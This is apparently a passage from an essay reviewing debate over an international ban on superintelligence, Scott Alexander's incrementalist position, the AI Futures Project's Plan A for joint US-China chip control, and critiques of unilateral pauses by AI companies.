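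Eight chips is a very low limit. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander puts the price of an H100, a leading AI chip, at $40,000, so eight would cost about $320,000. In the Sable story, Galvanic uses 200,000 chips. A low limit leaves a margin for error, since nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. Better algorithms would keep reducing that amount, so the treaty has to cover research as well as chips.

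Yudkowsky and Soares say these measures would make little difference to most people. Reason's reviewer is hostile to the whole argument, but Transformer's finds the demands understandable given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Alexander describes the plan as largely borrowed from the approach to nuclear weapons, which makes it less outlandish than it first sounds. But he doesn't share their near-certainty of extinction, and he thinks delaying AI too much might carry its own risks, which are much harder to ignore if the chance of extinction is 20% rather than 95%.

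### What the incrementalists would do instead

Alexander begins the review by describing the programme of his own camp, the incrementalists. They want to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help responsible ones such as Anthropic stay in the race, and see more research into the goals AIs form and how they interpret commands. They would leave larger decisions until dangerous AI is close enough for people to understand the threat better and for the public to support action.

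According to Alexander, MIRI thinks any achievable gains in company responsibility, regulation and research would be orders of magnitude too weak. It also doubts that a warning shot will make the decision about a ban easy. Under the ban it wants, research into AI capabilities would restart only in some distant future when the prospects look better.

The programme is vaguest about its last step. Governments can't enforce limits on AI unless they can check what is happening inside data centres, and Alexander writes in a later post, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that the technology for this would take one or two years to get ready. If people waited for an unmistakable danger before starting on it, they might be unable to enforce limits when they decided to act. He seems aware of the problem, because he has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology.

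### Would rivals sign, and would they cheat?

Astral Codex Ten readers argued over the treaty in the comments under the review. Some thought rival powers would never sign. One reader answered that the same reasoning would rule out all arms control, yet treaties exist on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A sceptic replied that the great powers had built large arsenals before they agreed to limit them, and had kept enough to destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares ask them to stop before they start building the most advanced AI. Another reader said that if nuclear weapons didn't exist, the United States should try to get them as soon as possible and not trust any agreement against building them.

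But if the book is right, a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would kill whoever owned it. One commenter argues that if Xi Jinping were convinced of the threat, he would agree to mutual disarmament out of self-interest. This seems right, but he would have to be convinced of something close to the book's thesis. A leader who thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of making his country supreme might build it anyway, especially if he expected his rival to.

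Arms control also has a worse record than some of the treaty's defenders suppose. International investigators blamed Syrian government forces for further chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018, years after Syria had joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. This contradicts one defender's claim that Bashar al-Assad never used them again after the world condemned him.

Cheating on an AI treaty might be harder to detect than cheating on a nuclear one. One reader points out that a nuclear test, unlike a training run, shakes the ground on the other side of the world. A sceptic predicts that both the United States and China would sign and then build hidden clusters. Others reply that chip factories are hard to hide, and that a working cluster needs a lot of electricity, while a stored warhead needs little or none. The electricity argument works well for the huge data centres that companies use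 now. It is weaker near the book's limit, since a machine with eight H100s draws around ten kilowatts, about as much as a few kitchen ovens.

Better algorithms would be the hardest thing to police. A sceptic notes that companies made the reasoning models of early 2025 mostly by fine-tuning their existing models, which can take little computing power, and that they keep some advances as trade secrets. The reply is that inspectors only need to stop people from spreading a discovery or running it on a large cluster, not watch every programmer. A company that broke the rules would be running a criminal conspiracy, and its members might inform on it to save themselves.

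Such policing would probably slow progress a good deal without stopping it, and the treaty would need to succeed almost completely. Many people still call the Non-Proliferation Treaty a success, although nine countries now have nuclear weapons, up from five acknowledged nuclear powers in 1968, when countries began signing it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a ban on superintelligence would have to work without a single such failure.

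### Moral clarity and keeping bridges open

Alexander's two camps also disagree about how to present their case. He writes that both say what they believe and don't want to adjust it for public relations, but each also thinks its own message is better public relations. Incrementalists think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with universities, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, focus-group-tested language and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case plainly.

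So when MIRI cited "moral clarity" to Alexander as a reason to fund it, the group was also making a claim about what works. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research, partly because it doubted that technical work would produce results in time. It described candour as a good default and a way to get its ideas into mainstream debate.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI later made a related complaint about effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. On X, he accused them of spinning things strategically when they should simply report their impressions, and of using a show of modesty to dismiss views they disliked. He also blamed them for supplying early money and talent to two of the leading AI companies. That charge directly concerns the incrementalists, because their programme includes helping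 Anthropic. Alexander replied there, arguing against Bensinger.

There is little evidence about which approach persuades people. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill recalls people who were annoyed even to hear an idea they considered dumb and certain never to happen. He guesses that an article by Yudkowsky in TIME was a big factor. That would support the incrementalists, but it is one person's guess about the people he had spoken to.

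The book's reception gives MIRI some encouragement. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, an anniversary post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, calls it an instant bestseller. Its admirers include Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. A blunt message can evidently appeal to people with very different politics. But people can buy or praise a book without supporting the treaty it proposes, and the post's three writers have an obvious interest in presenting its reception favorably.

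Alexander's moderation also helped bring readers to the book. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* comes from an Astral Codex Ten reader who had not thought much about AI risk and picked up the book because of his review. Collier thinks this kind of help is a mistake. She writes in Asterisk that AI safety advocates are tempted to embrace the book on the grounds that anything that draws attention to the danger must be good, but that details matter. Alexander recommends the book, though he doubts it will persuade people who have dismissed other warnings.

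Alexander has not always kept to the moderate tone himself. After the psychologist Steven Pinker declined to debate AI with him in public, Alexander (2026) published *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* in October 2026. He wrote that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, and he called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable.

### Plan A

Alexander's proposals became much more ambitious in the year after the review. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he still argued that AI safety would affect the race so little that it was unclear which side it would help. In July 2026 he backed Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese regime to slow and monitor AI development. He had written parts of it but was not listed as a co-author, partly so that he could discuss it as he liked.

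Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he had been in something like despair for a year or two. He feared an uncontrolled intelligence explosion in the late 2020s or early 2030s, but he also thought preventing technological progress was historically one of the worst bets a society could make. Plan A seemed to offer a way to slow down and still get the cures and wealth people hope for from AI.

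The plan starts with chips, because only a few companies can design or make the advanced ones, and the United States and China have power over them all. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could inspect. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5%. Neither government would have to trust the other. China would also have a reason to sign, since it is losing the race and the agreement would give it a tie.

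Companies would keep training AI in these data centres, under a limit on its capabilities that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI was about as capable as the most gifted humans, and people would use those AIs to work on alignment before anyone built a superintelligence. In the scenario, the superintelligence is built in 2040. Alexander says the date is there for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure.

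Plan A and the book's treaty both depend on controlling chips. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it takes, while the AI Futures Project wants to reach superintelligence as fast as it safely can, and has a timetable. The book's treaty would outlaw publishing AI research, whereas Plan A would require companies to release the research behind every AI they train. From 2030, Plan A would also bar them from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Any company with enough computing power could still use the published research to build a comparable AI, so no single company or government could keep the technology to itself.

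Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going more slowly is that the agreement would collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He also worries about the 1.5% of chips that inspectors would miss. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using them in secret would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until somebody could train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, and inspectors could no longer keep up. A long delay would also leave people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might prevent. He thinks the delay should last decades at most.

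These are good arguments against an indefinite ban, which would have to survive the same quarrels and cheating. They don't show that a decade or two is long enough to solve alignment. The rule on research may also make some of these problems worse. Anyone running hidden chips could use every published discovery, and each improvement in algorithms would bring university laboratories closer to being able to build dangerous AI. A ban on publication would at least slow this down.

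Alexander has a different worry about the research rule. A less idealistic government might adopt the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, but not the duty to publish, which spreads it.

Other critics said that the chip rules would create a surveillance state. Alexander answers that the rules resemble American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections but go unnoticed by most people. He guesses that the rules would move chipmaking from about the 50th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation to about the 95th. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that their treaty would hardly affect most people.

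In comments on that defence, Astral Codex Ten readers questioned whether regulators could tell AI chips from ordinary ones. One expected manufacturers to design chips that fall just short of any threshold, and regulators to respond by extending the rules to nearly every computer. Others replied that ordinary graphics chips are much less efficient for training, so regulators could restrict only the specialised kind. That is true for now, but the AI Futures Project accepts that if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might have to cap it or require chips that can't train AI.

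Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists complaints that the plan is far too slow, that it is still too fast, and that only a full pause would work. Alexander doesn't expect any government to consider the plan seriously before 2028 or 2029. Until then he wants to make it better known and to take easy, reversible steps. In that sense he is still an incrementalist, but he now has a definite idea of what the larger decision should be.

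### If there is no agreement

Alexander gives a well-designed pause a 40% chance, so he also has to consider what happens without one. His autumn 2026 post "Against SURA" argues against a view he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which holds that companies and countries worried about alignment should stop building advanced AI whatever their rivals do, and that worried employees should resign. The book's proposed treaty differs because it would bind everyone.

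According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen. He also thinks that many of the futures in which people survive depend on what the more safety-minded companies do without a pause, and that persuading those companies to drop out would ruin this fallback. Mowshowitz agrees that the fallback matters, but he doubts that a few more resignations would damage it and thinks they might even help. He starts from the view that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

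Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects to the fallback itself. As he describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the good companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before careless rivals caught up. He thinks this is equivalent to the openly nationalist case for racing, in which the good side has to build it first.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is one that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. If both fail, he doesn't want the better side to surrender. He thinks war is evil, for example, but he wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert.

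Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. This comparison fits better than Alexander's if a careful company's superintelligence would be about as deadly as a careless one's, but not if the extra care would make a large difference.

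A company may be able to pause on its own without giving up to its rivals. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander attacks a weak version of this idea and admits this late in his post. In Irving's version, a company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if its rivals don't follow. Irving concedes that a promise to do this might be harder to get from a company than a simple pause. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.
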